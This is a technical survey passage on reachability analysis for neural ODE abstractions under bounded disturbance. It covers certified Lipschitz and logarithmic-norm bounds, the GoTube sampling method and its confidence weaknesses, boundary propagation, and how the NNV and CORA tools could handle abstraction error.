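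In *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers*, Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese (2025) use the same approach when a network replaces a controller that solves an optimisation problem at every moment. They compute a tube of boxes for the system with the network, then add a ball large enough to cover the difference between the system's trajectories under the two controllers. *Robustness of Safety for Linear Dynamical Systems* (2021) also widens a tube after computing it, but to cover uncertain entries in the matrix A instead of an added disturbance.

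The bound on μ must hold on a region that contains both the disturbed and undisturbed trajectories. This region should be convex so that it also contains the line segments between them. Calculating μ only on the tool's original tube can give a false result. For example, suppose the network is N(x) = −x + 2·ReLU(x − 1) and the state starts at x = 0. Without a disturbance, the state stays at 0, where the slope is −1. With ε = 1.1, using μ = −1 would imply that the disturbed state always stays within 1.1 of 0. But a constant push of 1.1 moves the state past x = 1 at time 2.4, where the slope changes to +1, and the state reaches 15.7 by time 7.4.

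The user therefore needs a rough enclosure of the disturbed trajectories before calculating μ. Maidens and Arcak obtain one for undisturbed systems from a bound M on the speed ‖N(x)‖. In a time step of length h, a trajectory moves at most Mh, so one that starts within δ of a simulated point stays within δ + Mh of it. A disturbance can raise the speed to as much as M + ε. Maidens and Arcak calculate μ separately for each step because a single value for the whole run would be far too pessimistic. With a disturbance, if r is the bound at the start of a step and μ holds during that step, the bound at its end is e^(μh) r + ε(e^(μh) − 1)/μ. Solvers that handle the disturbance at each step also update the shape of the set.

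The error bound ε has a similar condition, since the solver certified it only on a region X, which for the tank is the range of levels from 0 to 2. The real level stays in this range up to time 5. If it left earlier, ε and the distance bound would both be valid until the moment it left, so the level would be at most 1.986 and could not leave at the top. It could not leave at the bottom either, because an empty tank fills. *Approximation and Controllability of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* (2026) uses this type of argument with Grönwall's inequality to choose a region before training the network. But the region's radius grows exponentially with time and the Lipschitz constants, and a large region makes it harder to keep ε and μ small.

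### Bounding L and μ for a neural network

Like ε, the bound on μ needs a proof that covers the whole region, not just sampled states.

The Jacobian of a feedforward network is a product of its weight matrices and diagonal matrices of activation slopes. A ReLU unit's slope is 0 for negative inputs, 1 for positive inputs, and undefined at zero. The undefined slopes do not matter because *Non-Euclidean Contraction Analysis of Continuous-Time Neural Networks* (2021) proves that, for any locally Lipschitz function on an open convex region, it is enough to bound μ at almost every state.

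Researchers have studied L much more than μ. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is NP-hard, as *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes, so no efficient general method is known. The easiest upper bound to compute for a ReLU network is the product of the norms of its weight matrices. If the tank network is written with two ReLU units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 0.5), this product is 2.40, while the true constant is 1.41. Using 2.40 instead of 1.41 raises the distance bound at 5 units of time from 74 to about 6,100.

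*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) uses the limits of the input region to get much tighter certified bounds, with computation that grows linearly with the number of layers. On small regions, its results approach the exact constant. CLEVER estimates L from sampled gradients and gives no formal certificate, according to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), so it cannot support a sound tube. Even an exact L leads to a bound that grows exponentially.

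A method in Davydov's *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025) can be adapted to bound μ directly. It starts from a box of states and passes lower and upper limits through the network, layer by layer, to bound each unit's input and therefore its slope. Multiplying the matrices with interval arithmetic then gives a range for every entry of the Jacobian J, and hence of J + Jᵀ. The method then builds a matrix from the upper limits of the diagonal entries of J + Jᵀ and the largest absolute values of the off-diagonal entries. Half of this matrix's largest eigenvalue is an upper bound on the Euclidean μ throughout the box. Davydov uses the eigenvalue test with a more general, learned measure of distance to verify a network that controls an inverted pendulum.

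Interval arithmetic ignores how the slopes depend on each other, which can make the bound much too loose. Suppose a network represents the undisturbed oscillator with ReLU units, writing y as ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y) and x in the same way. Except at zero, exactly one unit in each pair has slope 1. But on a box around the origin, interval arithmetic lets every slope range independently from 0 to 1. The Jacobian entry that should be 1 then ranges from 0 to 2, and the one that should be −1 ranges from −2 to 0. This gives μ ≤ 1 instead of μ = 0, so the bound again includes the factor of 4.4 × 10¹³ at time 10π.

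Splitting the box along both axes solves the problem here, because the slopes are fixed within each quadrant and the method gives μ = 0 on all four. Davydov also divides the region into smaller boxes to tighten the bounds, but the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) lists alternatives that keep more information about these dependencies, such as linear bounds, zonotopes and Taylor models. Taylor models give tighter results but take more computation.

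Another option is to design the network so that μ is small. For neural ODEs with a single layer, *Contractivity of neural ODEs* (2024) calculates the largest Euclidean μ over all activation slopes in a given range. *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (2025) looks for the smallest change to the weights that lowers this maximum to a chosen value. In a neural abstraction, changing the weights also changes the error f(x) − N(x), so the engineer would have to recertify ε. The change helps only if the lower μ outweighs any increase in ε.

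## GoTube and the sampling of trajectories

GoTube follows many trajectories of x' = N(x) and estimates how far apart they can get, whereas most reachability tools propagate a whole set. Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues introduced it in *GoTube* (2022) as a practical successor to Stochastic Lagrangian Reachability (SLR), an earlier sampling method by Gruenbacher and colleagues. Both methods rely on the flow map Φ(t, u). A system with disturbances has no such map, but parts of both methods still work.

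### Searching for the farthest state

The initial set is a ball with centre c and radius δ₀. At each time t on a fixed list, both methods look for the initial state u that ends up farthest from the trajectory of the centre, which means the largest value of

D(u) = ‖Φ(t, u) − Φ(t, c)‖.

A ball around Φ(t, c) with at least this radius contains every state the system can reach at time t. SLR also adapts the norm at each time, which turns the ball into an ellipsoid with a smaller volume.

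It is enough to search the surface of the initial ball. Since N is Lipschitz, two trajectories never meet, and running the equation backwards undoes the flow map. The flow map is therefore a homeomorphism, a continuous map with a continuous inverse. It sends the inside of the ball to the inside of its image and the surface to the image's boundary. The state farthest from Φ(t, c) must lie on that boundary, because any state inside the image has a neighbour slightly farther away. Its trajectory therefore started on the surface of the ball.

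Under the linear system x₁' = x₁, x₂' = −x₂, a ball of radius 0.1 around the origin becomes an ellipse by time 1, extending 0.272 from the origin along the first axis and 0.037 along the second. The farthest states started at (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0), both on the ball's surface. A random sample will almost never hit these points exactly, so the method must also bound how far the true maximum distance could exceed the largest sampled distance.

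### From samples to caps

GoTube repeats these steps for each time t:

1. Draw a batch of random states from the surface of the initial ball. Integrate them and the centre up to time t with an ordinary numerical solver.
2. Measure D(u) for every sample u, and let m be the largest value.
3. Compute each sample's stretching factor λ, which measures how strongly the flow map magnifies small differences near u.
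4. Convert λ into a cap radius r. The cap is the part of the surface within distance r of u, and r is small enough that D should not exceed τm anywhere in the cap. The user chooses the tolerance τ, for example 1.1.
5. Calculate from the sizes of the caps how likely they are to cover the farthest state. If the probability is below the required confidence, draw another batch and repeat.
6. Return the ball of radius τm around Φ(t, c).

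The original notation for τ is μ, which already stands for the logarithmic norm in the widening bound.

The stretching factor is the norm of F(t), the matrix of partial derivatives of Φ(t, u) with respect to u. This matrix obeys the variational equation

F' = J(x(t))F, F(0) = I,

where J is the Jacobian of N along the sampled trajectory. The solver can integrate F together with the trajectory. In the linear example F has entries e^t and e^(−t) on its diagonal, so λ = e^t for every sample.

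For most networks λ differs between samples. GoTube uses these differences to estimate Δλ, a limit on how fast λ changes per unit of distance on the surface. Within distance r of a sample, the stretching factor is then at most λ + Δλ·r, so D can exceed its value at the sample by at most λr + Δλ·r². GoTube chooses the r that uses up the whole margin:

λr + Δλ·r² = τm − D(u),

and therefore

r = (−λ + √(λ² + 4Δλ(τm − D(u)))) / (2Δλ).

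In the linear example, Δλ is zero, so the solution is r = (τm − D(u))/λ. Suppose τ = 1.1 and the largest sampled distance is close to the true maximum of 0.272. A sample at (0.1, 0) gets a cap of radius 0.01, which covers 3.2% of the circle. A sample at (0, 0.1) ends up 0.037 from the centre, so its cap has radius 0.096 and covers 32%.

SLR instead bounds λ over each whole cap with interval arithmetic, so its caps do not depend on a statistical estimate. It also runs gradient descent from samples outside the existing caps to find a larger maximum, which enlarges all the caps. The 2021 conference paper on SLR contained no implementation. When Gruenbacher and colleagues later wrote one, its running time became excessive even on small problems such as the Dubins car, a simple model of a vehicle, so they replaced the interval bounds with the estimate Δλ. They also replaced gradient descent with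 more samples, whose trajectories a graphics processor can compute in parallel.

### What the confidence covers

GoTube can fail because Δλ is too small or because the caps miss the farthest state. For a total confidence of 1 − γ, the proof requires avoiding each failure with probability √(1 − γ), which is about 99.5% when the total confidence is 99%.

GoTube gives a stronger kind of guarantee than many sampling methods. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* that many methods only bound the probability that a random trajectory ends outside the computed set. Such a set can miss a distant region that few trajectories reach. GoTube's 99% is the probability, over the random draws, that the ball at time t contains every trajectory.

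The calculation of the confidence has a weakness, however. Gruenbacher and colleagues take the probability that a sample's cap contains the farthest state to be the cap's share of the surface. If the shares are p₁, …, p_N, the confidence is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N).

This would be correct if every cap had the same size, but the samples near the farthest state have the smallest caps. In the linear example, the formula gives the cap around (0, 0.1) a 32% chance of containing a farthest state, but both farthest states are 0.141 away, outside the cap's radius of 0.096. GoTube also calculates its confidence from the cap areas, so it may have the same problem.

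Treating every cap as if it were the size of the smallest one avoids the problem, and the proven limit on SLR's sample count is derived this way. In the linear example, each sample then has a 3.2% chance of success, and 143 samples give 99% confidence. In ten dimensions, however, a cap with the same radius relative to the ball covers about one ten-billionth of the surface, which raises the number of samples needed to 36 billion. Most caps in a real run are larger than the smallest, so 36 billion is a worst case.

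The theorem also covers only one time t. If a tube has 1,000 balls, each with 99% confidence, the chance that all of them are correct could be far below 99%. To guarantee 99% for the whole tube regardless of how the errors are related, each ball would need 99.999% confidence. The tube also doesn't cover the times between those listed, so a safety argument needs a bound on how far the state can move between them.

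### Results from 2022

GoTube's main success was on longer time horizons. Gruenbacher and colleagues tested it on two neural networks that control CartPole, a standard problem of balancing a pole on a moving cart. One was a continuous-time recurrent network (CT-RNN) and the other a liquid time-constant network (LTC), whose neurons also follow differential equations. They compared GoTube with LRT-NG, a deterministic tool by some of the same researchers, and with two general tools, Flow\* and CAPD. The table gives the average volume of the tubes.

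| Controller | Time horizon | LRT-NG | GoTube, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT-RNN | 1 s | 3.9 × 10⁻²⁷ | 8.8 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| CT-RNN | 10 s | blew up | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| LTC | 0.35 s | 4.5 × 10⁻³³ | 4.9 × 10⁻³⁷ |
| LTC | 10 s | blew up | 8.7 × 10⁻²¹ |

The tubes from Flow\* and CAPD blew up even on the short horizons. For the CT-RNN system at 1 second, GoTube's tube has a volume over four million times smaller than LRT-NG's. Because the system has 12 state variables, this corresponds to a tube only about 3.6 times narrower in each direction. The two tubes also have different guarantees, since only GoTube's depends on random sampling.

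For the Dubins car, GoTube computed a 40-second tube at 99% confidence, using 20,000 samples and one hour of computation. The tubes from LRT-NG, Flow\* and CAPD exploded at about 20 seconds. *Robustness Analysis of Continuous-Depth Neural Networks* (Neubauer, 2023) shows that LRT-NG's wider tube overlaps a box of unsafe states that none of the sampled trajectories enters, which appears to be a false alarm, while GoTube's narrower tube avoids the box.

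GoTube did less well on some easier problems. On five classical systems with short horizons, its tube was smallest or tied for smallest on three, while LRT-NG produced the smallest tube for a robot arm and a model of a heart cell. Gruenbacher and colleagues acknowledge that GoTube may produce larger tubes on small tasks unless τ is very close to 1. They also report that the number of samples tends to grow very large as τ approaches 1 or γ approaches zero, and that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. GoTube also cannot yet handle differential equations with random noise.

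The GoTube paper describes the time horizon as arbitrary because, in its experiments, each additional time step took about as long as the previous one. Liu and colleagues prove a limit that seems to conflict with this. A method that uses only the end points of random trajectories can require on the order of (e^(LT)/r)ⁿ samples to recover the reachable set to within a distance r, up to constants that depend on n. Here L is the Lipschitz constant, T the time horizon and n the number of state variables. With L = 1 and n = 10, each extra unit of time multiplies the number of samples by about 22,000.

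The two findings are compatible because GoTube solves an easier problem. It estimates one radius instead of the shape of the set, it uses stretching factors as well as end points, and its tolerance is relative. In the linear example, m and λ both grow like e^t, so the smallest cap has radius 0.01 at every time and the number of samples does not have to increase. But a 10% tolerance adds 0.027 to the estimated radius at time 1 and 220 at time 10.

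### Where a disturbance breaks the method

The surface argument still holds with a disturbance. For any fixed signal d(t), x' = N(x) + d(t) is a time-dependent ordinary differential equation, and its flow map is again a homeomorphism. The state farthest from Φ(t, c) under that signal must therefore have started on the surface. Since this is true for every signal, a version of GoTube for disturbed systems would still need to sample initial states only from the surface.

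However, a disturbance gives each sampled state many possible end points, so D(u) becomes the largest distance over all disturbance signals of size at most ε. Finding it is an optimal-control problem, because the choice of d at each moment affects which later choices push the state farthest. The variational equation also gives the stretching factor under only one signal, but a valid cap needs a bound on that factor under all of them.

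GoTube can handle an equation that depends on time if the user adds a state s with s' = 1. A known force ε sin t then becomes ε sin s. This works only when the user has a formula for the force, and the user has no formula for abstraction error.

Drawing a random signal for each sample would not solve the problem either. The oscillator that starts at rest can reach a distance of 20ε by time 10π. Suppose we divide this time into equal intervals and set the force in each one to ε or −ε by a coin toss. The typical (root-mean-square) distance is then 6.3ε with 10 intervals, 3.1ε with 100, and only 1.0ε with 1,000. The random pushes mostly cancel, and they cancel more as the intervals get shorter. For a similar reason, Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023), in *Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets*, consider naive sampling poorly suited to disturbances in continuous time.

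A proposed improvement to the sampling uses Pontryagin's maximum principle, a condition that every worst-case disturbance signal must satisfy. The principle introduces a vector p(t) that obeys p' = −J(x)ᵀp. If the disturbance can be any vector of size at most ε, the worst one points along p, so d = εp/‖p‖. To find the state farthest in a given direction, p must point in that direction at the final time, but the state is known only at the initial time. Finding a trajectory that meets both conditions for every direction takes a lot of computation, and the search may settle on a signal that is not the worst.

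Lew and colleagues avoid the search by picking a direction p(0) on the unit sphere, starting at the surface point c + δ₀p(0), and integrating x and p forward together. They prove that the end points for all starting directions have the same convex hull as the reachable set. In the earlier rotating system, p turns with the state, so the disturbance always pushes outwards and moves the state by εt, the correct maximum.

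This would be a natural starting point for a version of GoTube that handles disturbances. The theorem requires a disturbance that can act on every state variable, which abstraction error does, but it also requires N to have a Lipschitz Jacobian, which excludes ReLU networks because their slopes jump. If the engineer certified ε in the maximum norm, the allowed disturbances form a box, and the method has to replace it with a slightly larger smooth set. The method must also pad a finite sample by a proven error bound to get an over-approximation, and the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

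No published version of GoTube appears to accept a bounded disturbance. *TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025), a later application, describes SLR as optimising over "disturbance realizations", but this does not match the SLR paper, and the formula in *TubeDAgger* itself takes the maximum over initial states only. The paper uses GoTube to train a controller by imitation. The method computes a tube around an expert controller's trajectories, lets the learner act while the state is well inside it, and returns control to the expert when the state strays too far. In simulated movement tasks, this reduced the number of switches between learner and expert. The tube serves as a practical threshold here, with a confidence of only 80%, so omitting the disturbance matters less than it would in a safety proof.

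### Widening GoTube's tube

An engineer could also leave GoTube unchanged and add the widening bound r(t) = ε(e^(μt) − 1)/μ to the radius of each ball. If GoTube's ball contains every undisturbed state with 99% confidence, and r(t) is a proven bound, the larger ball contains every disturbed state with at least 99% confidence.

GoTube's stretching factors cannot provide that bound, because they measure growth from time 0 to time t, whereas a disturbance enters throughout the run and grows from the moment it enters. Suppose x' = −x until time 5 and x' = x afterwards. Neighbouring trajectories converge and then diverge by the same factor, so the stretching factor at time 10 is exactly 1, but a constant disturbance ε moves the state by about 295ε by then. One could calculate the growth between intermediate times from the matrices F, but only along the sampled, undisturbed trajectories. The estimate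 Δλ also comes from samples, so the engineer would still have to bound μ separately.

Numerical integration leaves another gap, because GoTube's theorem assumes exact end points and an ordinary solver returns approximate ones without a proven error bound. The error is usually tiny compared with a 10% tolerance, but it can grow over time, as a disturbance does. If trajectories separate exponentially at rate 1, an error of 10⁻⁸ becomes 0.24 after 17 units of time. A solver that bounds its own error would close this gap, but it would need more computation. The tube widened by that bound would still have only a statistical guarantee, because the original balls do.

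### Propagating only the boundary

*Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2023) uses the surface property without random sampling. The method divides the boundary of the initial set into pieces and propagates each piece with an existing sound tool. If all the resulting sets lie inside the safe set, the images of the interior states do too, because the image of the boundary surrounds them.

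The argument fails if the safe set has a hole, since the image of the boundary could surround the hole while interior states end up inside it. Liang and colleagues therefore require the safe set to be simply connected, meaning that any loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the set. In three or more dimensions this condition is too weak. A hollow ball is simply connected, but a sphere inside its shell surrounds the cavity. The problem does not affect their neural ODE experiments, where the safe sets are boxes, or boxes in two of the coordinates. It could affect a task that involves avoiding a small obstacle, since the obstacle could lie entirely inside the image of the initial set.

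They tested the method with CORA, a tool that propagates zonotopes. On a two-variable neural ODE whose trajectories form a spiral, the boundary method succeeded with 16 pieces. The standard method, which divides the whole initial square, failed with 16 pieces and needed 49 to complete the proof. Including failed attempts with fewer pieces, the boundary method took 516 seconds, 72.2% less than the standard method's 1,856. On a 12-variable CartPole system, the standard method failed on the undivided set, while the boundary method succeeded without further splitting after about 7,400 seconds.

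If each side of an n-dimensional box is divided into k parts, the whole box has kⁿ pieces and its boundary has 2n·kⁿ⁻¹, so the boundary has fewer pieces only when k is larger than 2n. For 12 variables, this means more than 24 parts per side. At lower values of k, the boundary still has an advantage because each of its pieces is flat in one direction, so the tool starts with less uncertainty and the wrapping effect is smaller.

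This method still works under a bounded disturbance, although Liang and colleagues tested it only on undisturbed systems. Suppose a tool propagates each boundary piece under every allowed disturbance signal, and all the results lie in a safe set without holes or cavities. Under any one signal, the image of the whole boundary then lies in the safe set, and so does everything it surrounds. Since this holds for every signal, the disturbed system is safe for every initial state. Boundary propagation itself needs no change, but the tool that propagates the pieces must be able to handle d(t).

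## NNV and the propagation of star sets and zonotopes

NNV is a MATLAB tool that propagates whole sets through a neural network instead of following individual trajectories. The first version (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) analyses ordinary networks and control systems in which a network steers a physical process. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues extended it to neural ODEs in 2022 as NNVODE, which became part of NNV 2.0. Tumlin and colleagues presented NNV3 in September 2026.

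Edwards and colleagues claim that NNV cannot handle abstraction error. This is true of NNV's neural ODE layer, which offers no way to specify a disturbance. But for nonlinear equations NNV calls CORA, a reachability library that accepts time-varying disturbances. The limitation therefore lies in NNV's interface rather than in the reachability method, and NNV3 does not appear to have removed it.

### From layer to layer

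NNVODE analyzes a general neural ODE layer by layer, using each layer's output set as the next layer's input set. For a neural ODE block, it computes either the set at the final time or the tube over the whole interval, depending on the block's purpose.

For ordinary layers, NNVODE uses star sets. A layer first multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b. This turns a star set with centre c and generators gᵢ into one with centre Wc + b and generators Wgᵢ. The inequalities on the coefficients stay the same, and the result is exact.

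ReLU units are harder because they bend the set. Suppose a unit's input is a coefficient β₁ between −1 and 1. The exact method splits the star set in two: one part for β₁ ≤ 0, where the output is 0, and one for β₁ ≥ 0, where the output is β₁. A layer with k such units can produce up to 2ᵏ star sets. The approximate method avoids the split by adding a new coefficient β₂ for the output, with the constraints

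β₂ ≥ 0, β₂ ≥ β₁, β₂ ≤ (β₁ + 1)/2.

These describe the smallest triangle that contains the graph of ReLU on this interval. The usual zonotope enclosure is a parallelogram with twice the area, and it includes outputs as low as −0.5, although ReLU outputs are never negative.

Tran and colleagues tested one safety property on 45 networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Approximate star sets proved the property for 29 networks in 52 seconds, while zonotopes took 3 seconds but proved it for only 2. The exact method settled all 45 cases in 1,371 seconds.

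If a neural ODE block contains only linear layers, multiplying out their weights gives an equation z' = Az + c. Its flow map over time T sends z to e^(AT)z plus a constant vector, so NNVODE can treat the block like the linear part of an ordinary layer. For example, the triangle cut from the rotating square is rotated exactly, because the centre and generators rotate and the constraint β₁ + β₂ ≤ 0 stays the same. NNVODE therefore computes the exact set at chosen times, which is enough for a classifier, but like GoTube it doesn't cover the times in between.

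For a nonlinear block, NNVODE passes the set to CORA, which propagates it as a zonotope or a polynomial zonotope. A polynomial zonotope also allows products of coefficients, so it can represent curved sets such as the parabola (z, tz²). The user can fix the step size and other settings or let CORA adjust them during the run.

Each switch from star sets to zonotopes can lose information. If a tool replaces the triangle with the smallest upright box around it, the result is the whole square again. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems* (2021) notes that NNV also loses dependencies between variables in this way. Suppose a state x lies between −1 and 1 and a controller returns u = −x. A single star set for both variables can record that x + u is always 0, while two separate intervals allow any value from −2 to 2.

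### One step of conservative linearisation

CORA offers several algorithms for nonlinear equations. NNV's *Neural ODEs*, a tutorial in the tool's documentation, selects one based on linearisation. In conservative linearisation, the tool replaces the network with a linear function near the current set and treats the difference as an uncertain input. One time step works as follows:

1. Choose a point x\* near the centre of the current set, and write N(x) = N(x\*) + J(x − x\*) + r, where J is the Jacobian at x\* and r is the remainder.
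2. Guess a box R that contains every remainder that can occur during the step.
3. Compute all states that the linear equation x' = N(x\*) + J(x − x\*) + r(t) can visit during the step if r(t) may take any value in R at each moment.
4. Use the second derivatives of N to bound the actual remainder over all these states. If the bound does not fit inside R, enlarge R or split the current set, and try again.
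5. Use the set at the end of the step as the starting set for the next one.

The check in step 4 ensures that the guess in step 2 is sound, even though the remainder and the states visited depend on each other. A trajectory cannot leave the computed set unless its remainder first leaves R, which cannot happen while the trajectory is still in the set.

For example, take the one-neuron network N(x) = −tanh(x), states between 0.4 and 0.6, and a step of length 0.1. At x\* = 0.5 the linear part is −0.4621 − 0.7864(x − 0.5). If the tool guesses that the linearization error r lies between 0 and 0.01, solutions of the linear equation stay between 0.363 and 0.6. On this range the second derivative of N is positive and at most 0.765, so r lies between 0 and 0.0072, which confirms the guess. The computed set at the end of the step is [0.3631, 0.5490]. The exact solution of the neural ODE gives [0.3636,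 0.5482].

The remainder changes as the state moves, and the tool knows only its bounds, so r(t) is itself a bounded disturbance. Conservative linearisation would not be sound if it treated r as constant. With abstraction error, the linear equation becomes

x' = N(x\*) + J(x − x\*) + r(t) + d(t),

and the tool only has to replace the input set R with R ⊕ B, where B is the set of allowed disturbance values. If ε = 0.05 in the example, the input set grows from [0, 0.01] to [−0.05, 0.06], and the set at the end of the step becomes [0.3583, 0.5538].

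The disturbance also spreads the visited states farther from x\*, which raises the bound on r from 0.0072 to 0.0077. This increase is small here, but it can accumulate over many steps because the remainder bound grows with the square of the distance from x\*. The tool must therefore recheck the guess for R with the disturbance included, since adding ε to a remainder bound from an undisturbed run is not sound.

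A zonotope can represent B exactly if ε is a bound in the maximum norm. For a Euclidean bound, the tool has to enclose B, for instance in a box with sides of length 2ε.

This method is limited on ReLU networks because they have no second derivatives at their kinks. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues assume smooth activations, such as tanh and sigmoid, inside a neural ODE block. The method therefore suits the sigmoid abstractions of Edwards and colleagues, but not the ReLU abstractions of Abate and colleagues, which need a hybrid automaton. NNV 2.0 accepts hybrid automata as models of a physical process, but not as neural ODE blocks.

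### What NNV and CORA accept

The 2022 paper defines a neural ODE as z' = g(z), with no input. For linear blocks, it starts from the general form z' = Az + Bu + c and sets B = 0. Its formulation therefore has no term for the disturbance d.

The software offers more support for inputs than the paper suggests. In the NNV tutorial, the neural ODE layer wraps a class called NonLinearODE, which in turn wraps CORA's class for nonlinear systems. The user writes a function that returns the derivative from a state x and an input u, and specifies the number of inputs. However, the tutorial's function ignores u, and the user never specifies a set of values for it. The command that starts the analysis passes only the set of initial states.

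NNV uses the same NonLinearODE class for control systems. Another documentation page, *Neural Network Control Systems*, defines the class by x' = f(x, u, t) and gives the example of a pendulum with u added to its angular acceleration. When a network computes u from an uncertain state, u is known only to lie in a set, so the class has to handle a set of inputs. This was already the case in 2020, when Tran and colleagues analysed nonlinear physical models with network controllers. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also analysed adaptive cruise control models in which a neural ODE receives acceleration commands as inputs.

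An input set for a controller may not suit abstraction error, because many controllers change their command only once per control period. When Tran and colleagues converted a linear car model to discrete time, for example, they kept the input constant for 0.1 seconds at a time. Keeping abstraction error constant in the same way could miss reachable states, as constant disturbances did for the oscillator that starts at rest.

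CORA does not need this restriction. In *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*, Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2024) describe a competition problem in which a car follows a planned path with errors of up to 0.02 in its steering rate and 0.3 in its acceleration. Both errors can change arbitrarily over time. They are added to the equations, as d is in x' = N(x) + d. Including the reference path, the system has ten state variables. CORA used conservative linearisation with a step of 0.005 and proved in 40 seconds that the car avoids collisions and stays within its control limits.

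Another tool, JuliaReach, took 51 seconds on the same problem but modelled the disturbances as unknown constants, because it does not support time-varying ones. Its result therefore does not cover all the behaviour that CORA's does. However, CORA ignores the rounding errors of computer arithmetic. Geretti and colleagues describe the effect of these errors as usually negligible for CORA's main purpose, prototyping new algorithms, but a strict proof would have to account for them.

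An engineer could therefore analyse a sigmoid abstraction with NNV's existing components. The derivative function would return N(x) + u, where u has one component per state, and CORA would receive a box that bounds each component between −ε and ε. To offer this in the neural ODE layer, NNV's developers would have to let users specify the box and make the layer pass it to CORA. The analysis of the other layers would stay the same, since each layer uses only the set that the previous one produces. No published NNV experiment appears to use this approach.

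The 2023 statement thus gave Edwards and colleagues a fair reason to choose another tool, but it does not describe a limit on zonotope methods. Unlike GoTube, NNV would need little more than an extra function argument.

### What NNV3 added

NNV3 does not seem to have closed this gap. Tumlin and colleagues list neural ODEs among the features added in NNV 2.0. The additions in NNV3 concern uncertain weights, video and three-dimensional images, graph neural networks, fairness, networks with time-dependent inputs of variable length, and probabilistic analysis. The NNV team's entry in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), published in November, also mentions no change to neural ODEs.

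Two of the new features seem relevant. The first, ModelStar, analyses networks whose weights lie in known intervals. Letting the bias of the output layer vary by up to ε would turn N(x) into N(x) + d, but only for a constant disturbance d, because a bias keeps one value throughout a run. ModelStar also supports only fully connected and two-dimensional convolutional layers, not neural ODE blocks.

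The other candidate, the probabilistic mode, fits a simpler model to the network's outputs on sampled inputs and uses further samples to bound that model's error. In the settings that Tumlin and colleagues tested, the resulting set contains the output for at least 99.9% of inputs drawn from the sampling distribution, with 99.9% confidence. One could sample disturbance signals as well as initial states, but the set could then miss the worst case, as GoTube's could if it drew random signals.

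### Why linear blocks scale and nonlinear ones do not

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tested CORA's methods on three models of a damped oscillator, stopping any computation that took longer than two hours. Each model has an ordinary layer, a neural ODE block and an output layer. The block has the oscillator's two state variables plus zero, one or two added dimensions, which give the network more freedom to fit the data.

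| Added dimensions | Zonotopes, fixed step | Zonotopes, adaptive | Polynomial zonotopes, fixed step | Polynomial zonotopes, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.0 s | 574.5 s | 201.7 s | 654.0 s |
| 1 | 146.4 s | 4,205.0 s | 1,573.9 s | 3,440.9 s |
| 2 | 441.0 s | over 2 hours | over 2 hours | over 2 hours |

Going from two to four state variables made the fastest method 13 times slower. Adaptive polynomial zonotopes gave the smallest sets in the two cases they completed, but the differences were minor, so Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used fixed-step zonotopes for all later nonlinear tests. The main text treats this block as nonlinear, but the appendix lists no nonlinear activation for its layers. Either way, the times are for CORA's nonlinear methods.

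They also generated six random networks with two nonlinear blocks each. With the widest input sets, the analysis took 3.1 seconds for blocks with two state variables, and 244 and 1,226 seconds for the two networks with five-variable blocks. Extra network inputs and outputs affected the analysis time much less than extra state variables did.

Making the input set one quarter as wide cut the analysis time from 1,226 to 168 seconds for one of the two networks with five-variable blocks, but by only 20 seconds for the other. A disturbance also widens the sets, so it may slow the analysis of some networks considerably.

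Linear blocks can be far larger. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues trained six classifiers, each with one linear block, for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. They checked whether the predicted digit could change if every pixel changed by up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. The table gives their results for 50 images per model.

| Classifier | State variables in the block | Images proved robust | Average time per image |
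|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, small | 10 | 98% | 0.12 s |
| Fully connected, medium | 16 | 98% | 0.21 s |
| Fully connected, large | 16 | 96% | 0.50 s |
| Convolutional, small | 676 | 86% | 17.6 s |
| Convolutional, medium | 1,690 | 100% | 294 s |
| Convolutional, large | 2,704 | 100% | 1,736 s |

The remaining images are not necessarily vulnerable, because the approximate star sets may include outputs that no real image produces.

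The increase from 4 to 2,704 state variables is weaker evidence about neural ODEs than it seems, because with a fixed integration time, a linear block computes the same function as one ordinary linear layer with weight matrix e^(AT). Each of these classifiers is therefore mathematically equivalent to a standard network with no differential equation. In the convolutional models, the block also passes its state through a layer of only 10 neurons, so A has rank at most 10. The block can therefore move the state in at most 11 independent directions, including one from the constant term.

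Most of the 1,736 seconds probably went into layers other than the linear block. Tran and colleagues found that ReLU and max-pooling layers account for most of the computation in convolutional networks, and the convolutional classifiers contain ReLU layers. The exact map for the linear block requires one matrix exponential, which the tool can reuse for every image. The map has no remainder to bound, needs no small time steps and works equally well for large and small sets.

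A nonlinear block has none of these advantages. CORA has to linearise it again at every step and bound the remainder, which requires bounds on the second derivatives. With n state variables, each of the n outputs has n² second derivatives, so the total is 64 for n = 4 and about 20 billion for n = 2,704. In NNV's five-variable tutorial example, CORA would have to repeat this work for each of 200 time steps.

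Large sets make the problem worse. Splitting a set tightens the remainder bound, but halving its width in every direction takes 2ⁿ pieces. Splitting can be necessary even with few variables. Geretti and colleagues report that for two coupled oscillators with five variables in total, CORA had to split the initial set into 13 parts and took 870 seconds, even with a polynomial method more precise than linearisation. The error would have grown uncontrollably without additional measures to shrink the set during the run.

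Linear blocks would lose part of their advantage under a disturbance. A block would no longer act like a single layer, because the tool would also have to enclose the disturbance integral from the exact formula for linear systems. Enclosing it requires small time steps or some other bound on how the disturbance acts over time. But the tool could compute this enclosure once and reuse it for any initial set by adding it to the star set.

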